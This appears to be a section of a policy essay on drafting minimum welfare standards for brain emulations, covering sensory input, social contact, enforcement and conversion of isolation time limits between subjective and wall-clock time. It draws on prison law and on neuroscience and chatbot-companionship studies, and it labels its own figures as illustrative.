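The usual argument from irreversible damage is weaker for emulations, because an operator can undo lasting changes to memory or mood by restoring an earlier saved state, although the suffering will still have happened. Méndez justified the 15-day prison limit by the risk of lasting harm. A minimum for emulations therefore has to be based more on what isolation is like while it lasts.

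### An illustrative calculation

Cost also matters, and the main evidence on it is a remark by a sceptic. Mandelbaum argues that anyone able to copy a whole brain would find it "a small roadblock at most" to provide inputs, outputs and a few objects to interact with. He is discussing feasibility, but something easy to build is usually cheap as well.

The figures in this example are illustrative, and most are guesses. Suppose an operator wants to run a human emulation for 14 days at normal speed without any input. McGill paid its students $20 a day, or roughly $250 in today's money, so the example values the harm of one day to a typical person at $250. It also assumes that one person in 20 suffers an extra $5,000 of harm a day, which brings the average to $500 a day if the emulation is sentient. A simple virtual environment might prevent half of that harm. At a 20% probability of sentience,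 the environment prevents an expected $50 of harm a day. If it costs $25 a day to run, the operator would spend $350 over the 14 days to prevent $700 of expected harm.

The environment's cost equals its benefit if the probability of sentience is 10%, and is twice its benefit if the probability is 5%. Excluding the rare severe cases would also halve the benefit, so cost and benefit would then be equal at a probability of 20%.

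A critic could fairly call this false precision, since nobody can measure the probability of sentience and the dollar value of a day's misery is hardly more certain. That uncertainty is also a reason not to let operators do the calculation for each run, because an operator could save $25 by entering a 5% probability of sentience instead of 20%. The drafter can instead make the comparison once for a whole class of emulations, using a wide range of figures, and ask only whether protection is cheap across most of that range. It probably is for a basic environment. The comparison cannot determine whether the floor should be six hours of input a day or ten, and the drafter should admit that this number is partly a convention.

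If isolation is the subject of the research, the operator would lose the study as well as $25 a day under the floor, which is a far greater loss. The calculation does not settle such cases. The reason to apply the floor to them is the same as the reason to have one at all, which is that operators are poor judges of harms from which they benefit.

The science behind a rule can also change after the rule is written. Research on isolated hemispheres has moved quickly, and someone drafting a rule in 2024 would have had the 2020 scans but not the later scans or the findings on children's slow waves. The rule should therefore list findings that would trigger an early review. One would be that whole brain emulations fall into deep sleep within minutes of losing their input, which would greatly weaken the case for protecting them after that point. The existing minimum should stay in force until a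 review is complete, because otherwise operators could escape it by commissioning a doubtful study.

### Who would enforce it

Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, accepts that emulations would be extremely vulnerable, since they would depend for everything they need on one operator, who could withhold it at will. But he does not trust central regulators to protect them, because the officials who write and enforce the rules would be just as imperfect and mostly self-interested as the operators.

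His evidence comes from existing institutions. Several studies found that mandatory reporting and child protection investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing. Researchers lack good criteria for judging whether the review boards that approve experiments protect the people in them. America's Animal Welfare Act leaves out rats and mice, the species that laboratories use most, and some scholars think officials enforce it too weakly. Licences to create emulations could be worth a great deal, so companies would try to gain influence over whoever granted them.

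Chomanski would rather rely on competition. Human emulations could earn money, pay private agencies to protect them, and switch agencies if the service was bad. They might also choose their citizenship, so that governments competed for their taxes. An agency would have a financial reason to look for mistreated emulations, because each would be a potential customer. Electricity use might reveal secret laboratories.

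This plan is weakest in the situation that a floor addresses. An emulation in a low-input state may have no wages, no knowledge that agencies exist and no way to send a message, which would keep it from leaving a bad provider for a better one. Chomanski's partial answer is that people could sign a contract with an agency before their brains are scanned, if the emulation counts as the same person. That would help those who planned ahead, as long as the operator gave the agency access.

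He concedes that emulated animals could not buy protection. He suggests letting other people sue on the animals' behalf and keep part of the damages. These plaintiffs would benefit from there being some abuse to find, and he hopes that companies selling liability insurance to operators would keep the abuse down.

His doubts about regulators are reasonable, but lawsuits would work better with a floor. A plaintiff who had to prove that an emulated mouse was suffering would have to deal with every dispute about consciousness. If the law set a floor, the plaintiff would only have to show from the logs that the mouse had gone three days without input. The floor would also need its own list of protected species, because the Animal Welfare Act's definition of an animal leaves out mice, which may well be the first mammals emulated.

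## Writing the requirement for sensory input

A brain model has no senses until someone connects it to a body, so the drafter of a requirement for sensory input must first specify what the body has to do. The drafter must then decide which senses the body has to supply and how an inspector can check that they work.

### What an adequate body has to do

Zanichelli and colleagues describe a debate about how closely an emulation's body must match the original. People who want a close match point out that learned movements depend on the size and weight of particular limbs, and that hormones and other body chemistry constantly affect mood and drives. In a different body, a dancer's emulation might lose her skills and not feel like herself. Their opponents reply that people lose limbs, or live with artificial cochleas or retinas, without becoming someone else. If so, an "adequate" body only has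 to let the emulation act on its surroundings and sense the resulting changes.

This works only if the emulation can adapt to its new body, and some can't. Zanichelli and colleagues base their hardware estimates on models without long-term plasticity, the lasting changes in connections that store memories. Such a model could not learn to use an unfamiliar body, so a drafter should require a closer match for it. Even an emulation that can learn may need time and effort to get used to its body, according to Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 Future of Humanity Institute roadmap.

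Requiring an adequate body is also not enough as a minimum standard. The debate is about what a brain model needs to work and remain the same person, not what it needs to avoid misery. An emulated person who could move a cursor around an otherwise blank screen would have a feedback loop and very little else.

### Which senses to require

The Conversation's *Silicon soul* distinguishes senses of the outside world from senses of the body. Game software covers only part of the first group, mainly sight and sound. The body senses are easier to supply than they may seem. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that a body model can generate signals about limb position internally, and that balance requires very little computation. A simple model of blood oxygen could link exertion to the state of the brain, and models of nutrients and hormones could produce hunger.

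A drafter should require signals for body position, balance and the body's internal state whenever an emulation is running. These signals take few resources to provide, and no deprivation experiment shows what happens to someone who loses all of them.

Pain should be an exception. Sandberg suggests in Live Science that researchers could give emulated animals virtual painkillers or leave out their pain systems. Pain protects a real body from injury, but a virtual body can be made impossible to injure. Hunger is a harder case, because food may be one of the few pleasures available to an emulated mouse. The rule could let operators choose whether to include hunger, but require them to keep food within reach if they do.

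Existing models supply some of these senses. *The embodied brain* (2026), a review, lists BAAIWorm, a worm simulation that joins a brain model, a body and an environment in a loop. The fly body that Eon and several other groups use has virtual eyes and antennae, as EPFL's *Simulating how fruit flies see, smell, and navigate* explains. The most complete set of senses so far is probably in *The cyborg fly* (Muñoz Arias, 2026), which gives two fly models, one based on a female's wiring and one on a male's, vision, smell, taste, touch, joint position and, in flight, balance. Each sense enters through its own "port", software that turns a physical quantity, such as the angle of a joint, into signals to named sensory neurons. Ports would be a convenient place for an inspector to keep logs.

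Less is available for mice. *Mus siliconus* (Oota, Yokota and Mori, 2026) proposes a virtual mouse with muscles, whiskers and touch-sensitive paws. It would run on simplified oscillators instead of a mapped brain, so it would not be an emulation, but an operator could reuse its body for an emulated mouse. Its four main components do not include smell.

How much computing good surroundings need, compared with the brain model, depends on the species. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a convincing environment for all the human senses would need several hundred trillion operations per second, a tiny fraction of what a human brain model would need. But Zanichelli and colleagues put a mouse brain with simplified neurons at about 100 trillion, so surroundings good enough for a human could take more computing than the mouse brain. Most of that would go on graphics, which matter less to a mouse.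 Some inaccuracy is also tolerable, since people overlook changes of up to 20% in the length of an object they aren't attending to. A minimum requirement should have operators spend money on variety first.

### Why the amount of signal is the wrong measure

The goggles and white noise used at Manitoba did more harm than darkness and silence, yet they would have satisfied a rule that counted signals. An operator could supply constant input like this by accident. In the simplest touch formula from Oota and colleagues, a sensor's signal is proportional to the force above some threshold, so a paw resting on the floor would send the same signal for hours. Real touch receptors adapt, so their signal weakens under constant pressure, and a more complex formula from Oota and colleagues can reproduce this.

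Information theory offers better measures. The entropy of a signal is its average unpredictability in bits: H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible value. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0.

Suppose that a lamp in a virtual cage is either on or off for each whole minute. Three quantities describe what it offers a mouse:

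- Surprise is the entropy of the next minute for someone who knows the current one.
- Pattern is how much knowing the current minute reduces uncertainty about the next.
- Control is how much it helps to know, in addition, whether the mouse has just pressed a lever.

If the lamp switches at random in one minute out of ten, surprise is 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15, or about 0.47 bits. The lamp is on half the time, so someone who did not know its current state would face 1 bit of uncertainty about the next minute. Pattern is therefore 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits.

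| What the lamp does | Time on | Changes per hour | Surprise (bits) | Pattern (bits) | Control (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays on | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is on or off at random each minute | 50% | 30 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Switches every minute | 50% | 60 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Switches at random, one minute in ten | 50% | 6 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Switches when the mouse presses a lever, one minute in ten | 50% | 6 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

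The constant lamp scores highest on the amount of light. A lamp that flashes at regular intervals scores well on the number of changes, and pure noise, which isolated soldiers found annoying, scores well on surprise. The last two lamps look the same to an observer and differ only on the measure of control. The yoked experiments on rats and monkeys suggest that this difference matters to the mouse.

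Emulation makes control harder to measure. Suppose the operator records the lamp, restores the mouse to its saved starting state, disconnects the lever and plays the recording. If the software always gives the same result from the same start, the mouse will press the lever at the same moments, and its measured control will again be 0.47 bits. The mouse's experience is also the same, so it is hard to say what it has lost. But with any small difference between the runs, the presses would no longer match the lamp, and the lever would visibly do nothing. An inspector should therefore block a press now and then and check that the lamp doesn't change.

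Drafters should not set a target in bits, but they can use the measures as alarms, because a score that stays at zero for hours means that something is wrong. Nobody knows how many bits a mouse needs, and the figure changes with how often the software samples the signal. An operator could also loop an hour of film, which would still score well minute by minute long after the mouse had memorized it.

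### Checking that input reaches the mind

Eon's fly received visual signals that hardly affected its behaviour, and the same can happen with other senses. Muñoz Arias found that every sense reached the fly models' networks but only some affected what the flies did. Sugar on the mouthparts made both flies extend them. But when all the senses were on, the signal from sugar under the feet never reached the neuron responsible for that movement.

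Measuring brain activity would not solve this problem. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, built a model from the female fly's wiring and tested its response to odours. A faint signal switched on about two thirds of the neurons in a region that handles odours, and they stayed on after the signal stopped. In a real fly, 5 to 10% of these neurons respond to an odour. Two different odours also produced nearly the same response, with a 90% overlap among the most active cells. An inspector would have seen plenty of activity, even though it barely distinguished one odour from another. When Minnick and colleagues weakened one class of connection, activity followed the input and the overlap fell below 50%. Presenting two stimuli and comparing the responses is therefore a simple test of whether a channel works.

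Normal behaviour doesn't guarantee that an emulation's senses are connected properly either. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a model of a worm's 302 neurons to the body of a fly. They routed signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's sensory neurons at random, regardless of whether a neuron normally handled touch or smell. They then trained a separate network to turn the worm's output into leg movements, and the body walked like a real fly. If the worm model could feel anything, its sensations would have been scrambled. A standard should require operators to connect each sense to the neurons that served it in the original animal.

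It can be difficult to tell what a brain model contributes to behaviour. Minnick and colleagues' simulated fly reached 95% of the odour sources in its test arenas, but only 2% when they replayed its leg commands with its senses off. When Muñoz Arias rebuilt the system, the navigation came from a rule that the programmers had written by hand, and the network supplied only a single number. The drop to 2% is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that the brain model uses smell to find its way. Muñoz Arias's own model comes with a register of about 150 assumptions, each with its source and a way to test it. Operators should have to publish a similar register, so that inspectors know which behaviour comes from the emulation and which from the software around it.

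### The species or the individual

The list of required senses should depend on the species being emulated. A mouse relies heavily on smell and its whiskers, though most human designers would probably start with sight. In 2008 virtual reality had no simulated smell, mainly because no device could deliver it. An emulation needs no such device, since software can activate its smell neurons directly, as the fly models do.

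An individual can still differ from the rest of the species. Someone blind from birth has never used visual signals and might find them confusing or unpleasant. In *What do we owe to Novel Synthetic Beings*, McKeown argues that a being's body shapes its options, preferences and values, so we cannot work out what we owe it from its mind alone. McKeown is writing about artificial intelligence, but the argument applies at least as well to a person whose life was shaped by touch and hearing. The standard should require the senses the person used before the scan, at the quality they were used to, and let them ask for others.

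If the requirement for animals used an individual baseline, a laboratory could scan mice that it had raised in the dark or bred without a sense of smell, and then owe them less sensory input. The species list should therefore apply to animals unless the loss was natural or came long before anyone planned the scan. In those cases, the operator should have to enrich the remaining senses to make up for the loss.

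Scanning can also lose a sense that the animal had. Muñoz Arias's female fly turned to follow a moving pattern only when the pattern moved to the right, because the data lack cell-type labels for much of the left eye and the brain area that serves it. An operator should not be able to count the left eye as a working channel, or treat the missing vision as the fly's natural baseline.

### Darkness, quiet and rest

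A minimum could do harm if operators met it by bombarding the emulation with stimuli, so a standard should also have upper limits. The Mandela Rules, for example, ban constantly lit cells as well as dark ones. The simplest way to set most of these limits is to require that input be available, not that the emulation receive it all the time. An emulated person could then close their eyes, leave a noisy room or go to bed.

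Some limits still need numbers, because an operator could make the whole virtual world bright and loud. For a human, the rule might guarantee eight hours of darkness and quiet in every 24, and cap the loudness of any sound the person cannot turn off. Darkness should mean only that the lights are off. A person in a dark bedroom still feels the mattress and their own breathing, so an operator should not be allowed to cut off every sense during those hours.

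### A way out

People in the flotation trials could turn on a light by waving an arm. An emulated person whose virtual body has failed cannot do this, so the software has to detect the attempted movement in the brain model itself, much as a brain-computer interface detects a paralysed patient's intended movements. The software should then restore normal surroundings at once, without staff approval. If it only paused the emulation, the person would depend on the operator to restart it.

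The operator should test the control at the start of every low-input session. The person should confirm about every ten minutes that they want to continue, and the software should end the session if they don't, since they may have panicked or become unable to signal. If one copy asks to leave, the session should end for every copy that started from the same state, since the others may be about to ask.

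A mouse cannot confirm anything, so its operator could instead give it a busy space and a dark, quiet one with an open door between them, and record where it goes. The software should also end a session when the mouse shows signs of distress that the standard lists in advance, such as long periods of freezing or repeated attempts to escape. Someone outside the project also needs the power to stop the run.

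These signs are visible only if the animal controls its own body. When Muñoz Arias touched one antenna of the male fly, the fly backed away in 27 of 32 runs. When Muñoz Arias also drove it to walk at full speed, the same touch barely slowed it. An inspector watching it then would have thought that it didn't mind the touch. The software should look for attempts to withdraw in the brain model, before other commands can mask them.

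### An illustrative specification for a mouse

The numbers in this specification are guesses, meant only to show what a checkable rule could look like. All times are in the mouse's subjective time. Social contact needs its own rule.

| Channel | Minimum | How the operator logs it | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smell | Five odours in different places, with a different one introduced each day | Signals to smell neurons, and a weekly test with two odours | No new odour for 48 hours, or responses that do not differ |
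| Touch and whiskers | Three textures, nesting material and something to climb | Contacts and the signals they cause | Silent or constant signals for ten minutes while the mouse moves |
| Position and balance | Always on | Comparison of signals with the body's movements | A gap of more than one minute |
| Inner signals | Heartbeat, breathing and warmth, plus food if the mouse can feel hunger | State of the body model and its signals | A gap of more than one minute, or hunger with no food for six hours |
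| Sight | 12 hours of dim light and 12 of darkness each day | Light level at each eye | More than 14 hours of either in a row |
| Hearing | Varied sounds every day, and a quiet place at all times | Sound level in each part of the cage | No varied sound for 24 hours, or no quiet place for one hour |
| Control | A lever that works a lamp, and an open door to a quiet space | Record of use, and a weekly test that blocks a press | Either out of order for more than one hour |

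If every channel fails at once, the software should pause the mouse immediately. Faults that engineers cause on purpose during tests need separate rules.

An operator could satisfy every row of this table, with no breach in the logs, and still give the mouse almost nothing to explore. The cage could be barely bigger than the mouse, with three floor textures, a scrap of nesting material and a single step to climb. Five odours would drift from the corners but never lead to anything, and the "different" odour each day would come from a set of six. The lever would dim the lamp slightly, and the door would open onto a bare cupboard.

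Operators would find new tricks even if the drafter added a row for each known one, so it would be better if they did not design the cage themselves. Unlike a real cage, a virtual one costs almost nothing to copy, so a public body could commission a good one from people who study mice and require operators to keep their mice in it except during approved experiments. Inspectors could then check mainly that the software was unaltered and that the mouse still explored. A mouse that lived there for long enough would learn every corner, so the public body would have to keep changing the cage.

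## Writing the requirement for social contact

A public body can design a good virtual cage once and copy it to every laboratory, but social contact has to come from someone. A requirement for social contact must therefore specify who counts as company and how much contact the operator must provide.

### What counts as contact in prison

The UN and European prison rules both refer to meaningful human contact, but Róisín Mulgrew, a law lecturer at the University of Galway, points out that neither defines it. The fullest definition comes from experts convened by Penal Reform International and the Essex Human Rights Centre. They held that contact must be face to face, without physical barriers, and more than fleeting, and that it must allow an empathetic exchange. Prison staff, other prisoners, relatives or friends can provide it. Delivering food or medicine to the cell door doesn't count, nor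 does shouting through walls or vents. Contact must also go beyond what prison routine, a criminal investigation or medical care requires.

Most of this carries over to an emulated person. But the experts also wanted contact to be "direct rather than mediated", and everything that reaches an emulation passes through software. The drafter could instead require that each side can perceive and answer the other without long delays, and that neither is following a script.

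### Canada's two hours

Canadian law sets a daily amount of social contact for prisoners in Structured Intervention Units, which replaced administrative segregation in 2019. Each prisoner must have an "opportunity" to spend four hours a day out of the cell and to interact with others for two. The prison service's directive says that meaningful contact includes, but is not limited to, visits, programmes, interventions and services, so almost any appointment could qualify.

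Sprott and Doob (2021), in *Solitary Confinement, Torture, and Canada's Structured Intervention Units*, compared this promise with the prison service's own records of 1,960 stays. In 56% of stays, the prisoner did not get the full two hours of contact on more than half of the days. In 79%, the prisoner did not get the full four hours out of the cell on at least half of the days. Sprott and Doob estimate that 28% of stays were solitary confinement as the Mandela Rules define it, and that another 10% were solitary confinement lasting more than 15 days. These estimates are based on time out of the cell, so they would miss prisoners who were let out but left alone.

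The prison service blamed faulty data and the pandemic, but Sprott and Doob found that the problems had started before the pandemic. Public Safety Canada's *Structured Intervention Unit Implementation Advisory Panel 2022 to 2023 Annual Report* shows that many prisoners were still not getting their four hours out of the cell. Some prisons evidently could comply. Of the 135 stays of 16 days or more in which prisoners rarely missed this time, 134 were in the Prairie region.

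The word "opportunity" causes much of the problem, because the law excuses missed hours if the prisoner refuses them. In 11% of stays, the prisoner refused to leave the cell at all on more than half of the days. The data do not show why, or what staff had offered instead. Information was also slow to reach outsiders. An advisory panel asked for data in November 2019 but had received none when its mandate ended in mid-2020 (Doob and Sprott, 2020). An emulation's contact log should therefore go to the inspector automatically.

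### What a lack of company does to the brain

Healthy people notice a lack of company within hours. In *Acute social isolation evokes midbrain craving responses similar to hunger* (Tomova and colleagues, 2020), 40 adults spent ten hours alone without email, social media or fiction, and 36 felt lonelier afterwards. On another day, the same people went ten hours without food. After each session, the researchers scanned the participants' brains while showing them pictures of food, social activities and flowers. In part of the midbrain, pictures of social activities produced a stronger response after isolation than after fasting, while pictures of food produced a stronger response after fasting.

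The comparison with hunger is loose. The social effect appeared only when the researchers defined the region by its response to reward and novelty, not by its anatomical borders. The response was also not significantly stronger than on an ordinary day. *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation* describes another experiment, in which loneliness grew with each hour alone, but the effect was about half as large as the effect of missing food on hunger.

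These results support requiring contact every day, so that an operator can't leave an emulation alone all week and make up for it at the weekend. They don't justify prohibiting ten hours alone, which plenty of people spend without coming to harm. Tomova and colleagues also found that people who were lonelier to begin with craved company less after isolation. An emulation that has been alone for months might stop asking for company, and its operator should not assume that it is content.

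*A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis* (Liu, Rahman et al., 2025) describes more of the mechanism in mice. The longer adult sisters were kept apart, up to five days, the more time they spent together when reunited. One group of neurons in the hypothalamus is active when a mouse is alone, and another becomes active when company returns and inhibits the first. Mice avoided the place where researchers artificially switched on the isolation neurons, so the state is probably unpleasant. A faithful emulation of a mouse would include these neurons.

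Touch mattered most to the mice. Blind mice reacted to isolation much as sighted ones did. Mice that spent three days behind a perforated divider, where they could hear and smell their sisters, were about as eager for company afterwards as mice that had been completely alone. This suggests that the Swiss minimum for rabbits, which requires that they be able to smell and hear one another, would do little to meet a mouse's need for company.

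An hour together satisfied the need for contact that had built up over five days apart. This doesn't show that an hour every five days is enough, because the mouse would still spend the days in between with that need unmet.

### Chatbots as company

A chatbot would be the cheapest companion for an emulated person, and early results were promising. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) tested conversations with a friendly, empathetic bot. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?*, 15 minutes with the bot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and the benefit appeared again when people talked to it daily for a week.

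Longer trials have been less encouraging. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 first-semester students. Each day, one group texted a randomly chosen fellow student, another chatted with a supportive bot called Sam, and a third wrote one sentence in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the human partners' did, and students were in a less negative mood after chatting with it than after writing in the journal. But students were more likely to return the empathy when their partner was a person. The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, suspects that people need the chance to give support as well as receive it.

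*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared the companion app Replika with word games in a 21-day trial of 183 participants. Replika had no overall effect on loneliness, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some versions of the AI tried to build a relationship and others kept their distance. People were sadder to part from the warmer versions, but these were no better for their emotional or social health than the colder ones.

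The largest trial found that personal conversations with an AI did harm. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI for 28 days. The sample was 12,365 people, according to Osmonbekov's *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (2026). Those who talked to the AI became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives than the control group, and ate dinner alone more often.

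Older adults may respond differently. Osmonbekov writes that a New York pilot with nearly 1,000 older adults reported a drop in loneliness. But *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three randomised trials, with 190 people in total, and found no significant effect. The margin of error included both a very large benefit and a very large harm.

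None of these trials tested people who had nobody else. The French participants may have become lonelier because they saw their friends less, which couldn't happen to an isolated emulation. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of the student trial, thinks AI companions could be valuable for more isolated people. So a chatbot may well be better than silence, and operators should be free to supply one. But it should count as part of the surroundings, like a radio. If it counted as social contact, operators would have little reason to pay for any other kind.

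### People, emulations and copies

The student trial also suggests that a stranger on a text channel can do some good, which is useful because a biological human cannot enter a virtual room in person. But the trial covered only two weeks of texting, and the students also met other people, so it is weak evidence for a standard. The drafter should ask for voice and a visible face where possible. Biological humans are suitable company only for an emulation that runs at close to normal speed.

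Another emulation could share the same room, meals and sense of touch. It would also be owed company, so two emulated people who get on could meet the requirement for each other. But an operator might create a second person just to satisfy the rule for the first. That person would need to have agreed to the arrangement before being scanned, and be free to leave it.

A copy of the same person is a harder case, and no experiment has tested it. If the original emulation has an inner life, so does the copy, and the two can support each other. But at first they have the same memories and little to tell each other, and they are likely to break down under the same conditions. Contact with copies should probably meet only part of the requirement.

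A simulated character might look like a person and give a convincing hug while having no inner life. The behavioural scientist Nicholas Epley told Osmonbekov that talking to a chatbot doesn't give people a sense of being known, because "there's nothing there". An operator might answer that nobody can be certain that an advanced AI has no inner life. The emulated person's impression would not settle the question, since a month with the warmer AI made Kirk and colleagues' participants more inclined to believe that AI is conscious. A fairer rule would let the operator count the character as social contact only if the operator accepts that a minimum standard protects the character too.

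### Lying about the companion, and erasing its memory

The standard should require operators to tell an emulated person truthfully what each companion is. If feeling known is what helps, an operator might get the benefit by saying that a simulated friend is real, and this could work for a while. But the person has no independent way to check, so discovering one lie would make them doubt every friend they have, including the real ones. If the standard allowed this, operators would also be tempted to fake all company, because faking it costs less. An emulated mouse has no such trust to betray, so the standard only needs to ask whether the substitute meets its need.

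Rollback can make one friend forget another, a problem that prisons don't have. Suppose two emulated people have been friends for a year, and the operator restores one of them to a state saved before they met. The other now has a friend who doesn't recognise her. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to an AI that could remember earlier conversations or one that could not. People noticed the difference, but it had little effect on their attachment or wellbeing. This is weak evidence about friends, since the conversations were short and few people expect a chatbot to know them well. Rolling back one friend destroys what the two had built together, even if they later become friends again. The operator should need the consent of both, and should treat the restored friend as a new companion. If both are restored to the same moment, neither is left with a friend who doesn't recognise her,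 but each still loses a year of her life, so this should need the same consent.

### Animals

A mirror or a video can show an animal what looks like a companion, and a video can add sound. Neither is likely to meet a mouse's need for social contact, because sight made no clear difference to the mice in Liu and colleagues' study, and sound and smell together were not enough. Monkeys rely more on sight, but photographs of other monkeys were among the treatments that failed to help Harlow's isolated infants.

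Soft touch was more effective. Isolated mice were less eager for company after 30 trips through a cloth-lined tunnel, while trips through a bare tunnel made no difference. The cloth quietened over 90% of the isolation neurons but activated only about 35% of the neurons that respond to reunion. An inspector who relied on the isolation neurons alone could therefore mistake soft touch for social contact.

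One strain of mice became very eager for company after isolation and two others only slightly so, which means a minimum set for the average mouse would be too low for some. Mice and other social animals should also have somewhere to be alone when they want to.

### Refusing company, and company from staff

An emulated person must be able to refuse company, or the operator is imposing it. The Canadian records show how easily a refusal can become an excuse for not providing contact. A refusal should excuse the operator only if the person had a real choice of companion and the log records what was offered. Someone independent should also talk to anyone who keeps refusing, because long loneliness may dull the wish for company. If two companions dislike each other, the operator should look for someone else.

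The Essex definition allows staff to provide contact, and an experimenter can be good company. But a memory test should not count, even with a friendly tester, because it is work and resembles the investigations and medical visits that the definition says are not enough by themselves. Time with an experimenter should count only when no data are being collected and the person can choose the topic or end the conversation. For a mouse, handling by an experimenter should not count as social contact.

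### A draft clause

The two hours come from the European Prison Rules. The seven days in point 6 have some support from animal research, and the other numbers are guesses. The review *Dynamic influences on the neural encoding of social valence* reports that the behavioural effects of isolation stay much the same from one hour to one week, and that the effects of chronic isolation emerge after at least two weeks.

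1. The operator must provide each emulated person with two hours of meaningful contact per subjective day. If no company is available for a whole day, the operator must pause the emulation.
2. Contact is meaningful if both sides can respond freely and the companion is a biological human or an emulation that this standard protects. Tests, research interviews and status checks do not count.
3. Copies of the person, and staff who work on the project, may together provide at most one of the two hours.
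4. The operator must tell the person truthfully what each companion is, and may not roll back a companion without the consent of both.
5. The person may refuse any contact. The operator still complies if it offered at least two companions who meet points 2 and 3 and logged the offer. After seven days of refusals, someone independent of the operator must speak to the person.
6. An emulated animal of a social species must live with a compatible emulated animal of its own species, with working touch and room to withdraw. If they fight, the operator may separate them for up to seven days while it finds another partner, and may use a simulated companion in the meantime. Animals of solitary species must be able to keep away from others.
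7. The log of all contact goes to the inspector automatically every day.

### Two borderline cases

An operator runs two copies of the same woman. They talk for three hours every evening and both enjoy it. A researcher also interviews each of them about her memory for an hour a day. This arrangement breaches the clause, because talking with a copy counts for only one hour of the required contact and the interview counts for none. The breach matters even though the women enjoy their talks, because both depend on the same operator and neither has anyone outside the project to tell if something goes wrong. The operator can comply by finding volunteers to talk to each woman for an hour a day, and still complies if the women decline, as long as the offers were real.

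In the second case, a laboratory runs one emulated mouse with a simulated sister that is warm and soft and grooms it. The mouse's isolation neurons stay quiet, and the mouse shows no sign of distress. The laboratory argues that a second emulated mouse would only add another animal that might suffer. This is a good argument, but the clause permits a simulated companion only as a stopgap after a fight, so the laboratory is in breach from the first day. The cloth tunnel only partly met the need of living mice, and only over a short time. Someone could test artificial companions on living mice for several months, and if the companions did as well as a real sister, the drafter should change point 6. Until then, the laboratory has to give the mouse a real partner or stop running it.

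## Converting time limits for minds that run faster or slower

Prison limits on isolation can use ordinary days because prisoners and guards experience time at the same rate. An emulation, however, could experience a year in less than an hour of its operator's time, or take weeks of that time to experience an afternoon. A rule requiring two hours of company a day for an emulation therefore needs a way to convert between the emulation's time and the operator's.

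### The formula and its numbers

The basic conversion is:

subjective time = speed factor × wall-clock time

The economist Robin Hanson, who wrote a book about a society of emulations, told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that emulations would typically run at 1,000 times human speed. At that speed, 15 subjective days pass in 21.6 minutes.

| Speed factor | Wall-clock time for 15 subjective days | Wall-clock time for two subjective hours | Subjective time in 15 wall-clock days |
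|---|---|---|---|
| 1/600 | 24.6 years | 50 days | 36 minutes |
| 1/100 | 4.1 years | 8.3 days | 3.6 hours |
| 1 | 15 days | 2 hours | 15 days |
| 1,000 | 21.6 minutes | 7.2 seconds | 41 years |
| 1,000,000 | 1.3 seconds | 7.2 milliseconds | 41,000 years |

The slowest speed in the table comes from a real supercomputer simulation of a human-sized cerebellum, with about 68 billion neurons, that ran 600 times slower than real time. Bradley and Saad (2025) mention it in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*. In *Enhanced punishment*, Roache describes, without recommending it, uploading a convict's mind and running it a million times faster than normal, so that a 1,000-year sentence takes eight and a half hours. At that speed, a limit of 15 wall-clock days would allow about 41,000 years of subjective time.

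A wall-clock rule can keep the right proportion of company and still leave someone alone for far too long. Suppose an operator gives a person running at 1,000 times normal speed two wall-clock hours of company in every 24. She would experience 83 days of company and then two and a half years alone.

If the speed changes during a run, the operator has to convert each interval separately and add the results. For example, an emulation might run for ten minutes at 1,000 times normal speed and two hours at 50 times, pause for a day, and then run for 12 hours at normal speed. It would experience 6.9 + 4.2 + 0 + 0.5, or about 11.6 subjective days, in just over 38 hours of real time.

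Neuroscientists already use a similar but inverted measure. *Constructive community race* (2025) defines the "real-time factor" of a brain simulation as wall-clock time divided by model time, the amount of time simulated. A speed factor of 1,000 is thus a real-time factor of 0.001. Anyone who confused the two would record 15 subjective days of isolation as 1.3 seconds.

Published speeds are also a poor basis for a compliance log. The timings in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) generally leave out the time needed to copy the neurons' signals to the host computer, as is standard when researchers compare hardware. An emulation would run somewhat slower while an inspector was monitoring it, because those signals would have to be copied. Logging model time directly would be simpler, since the software has to track it anyway.

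Researchers most want faster simulations for studying long processes, where a time limit also matters most. In *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*, Kurth, Senk and colleagues (2021) ran a model of a small cortical circuit faster than real time. They want such speeds for studying learning and development, which take hours or days of biological time.

### Talking across speeds

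For someone running at 1,000 times normal speed, an hour's talk with a biological human lasts about 42 subjective days. If the human speaks two and a half words a second, she waits nearly seven minutes for each word. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine an upload at this speed finishing the morning paper and sending a few emails while watching a dropped coffee mug fall.

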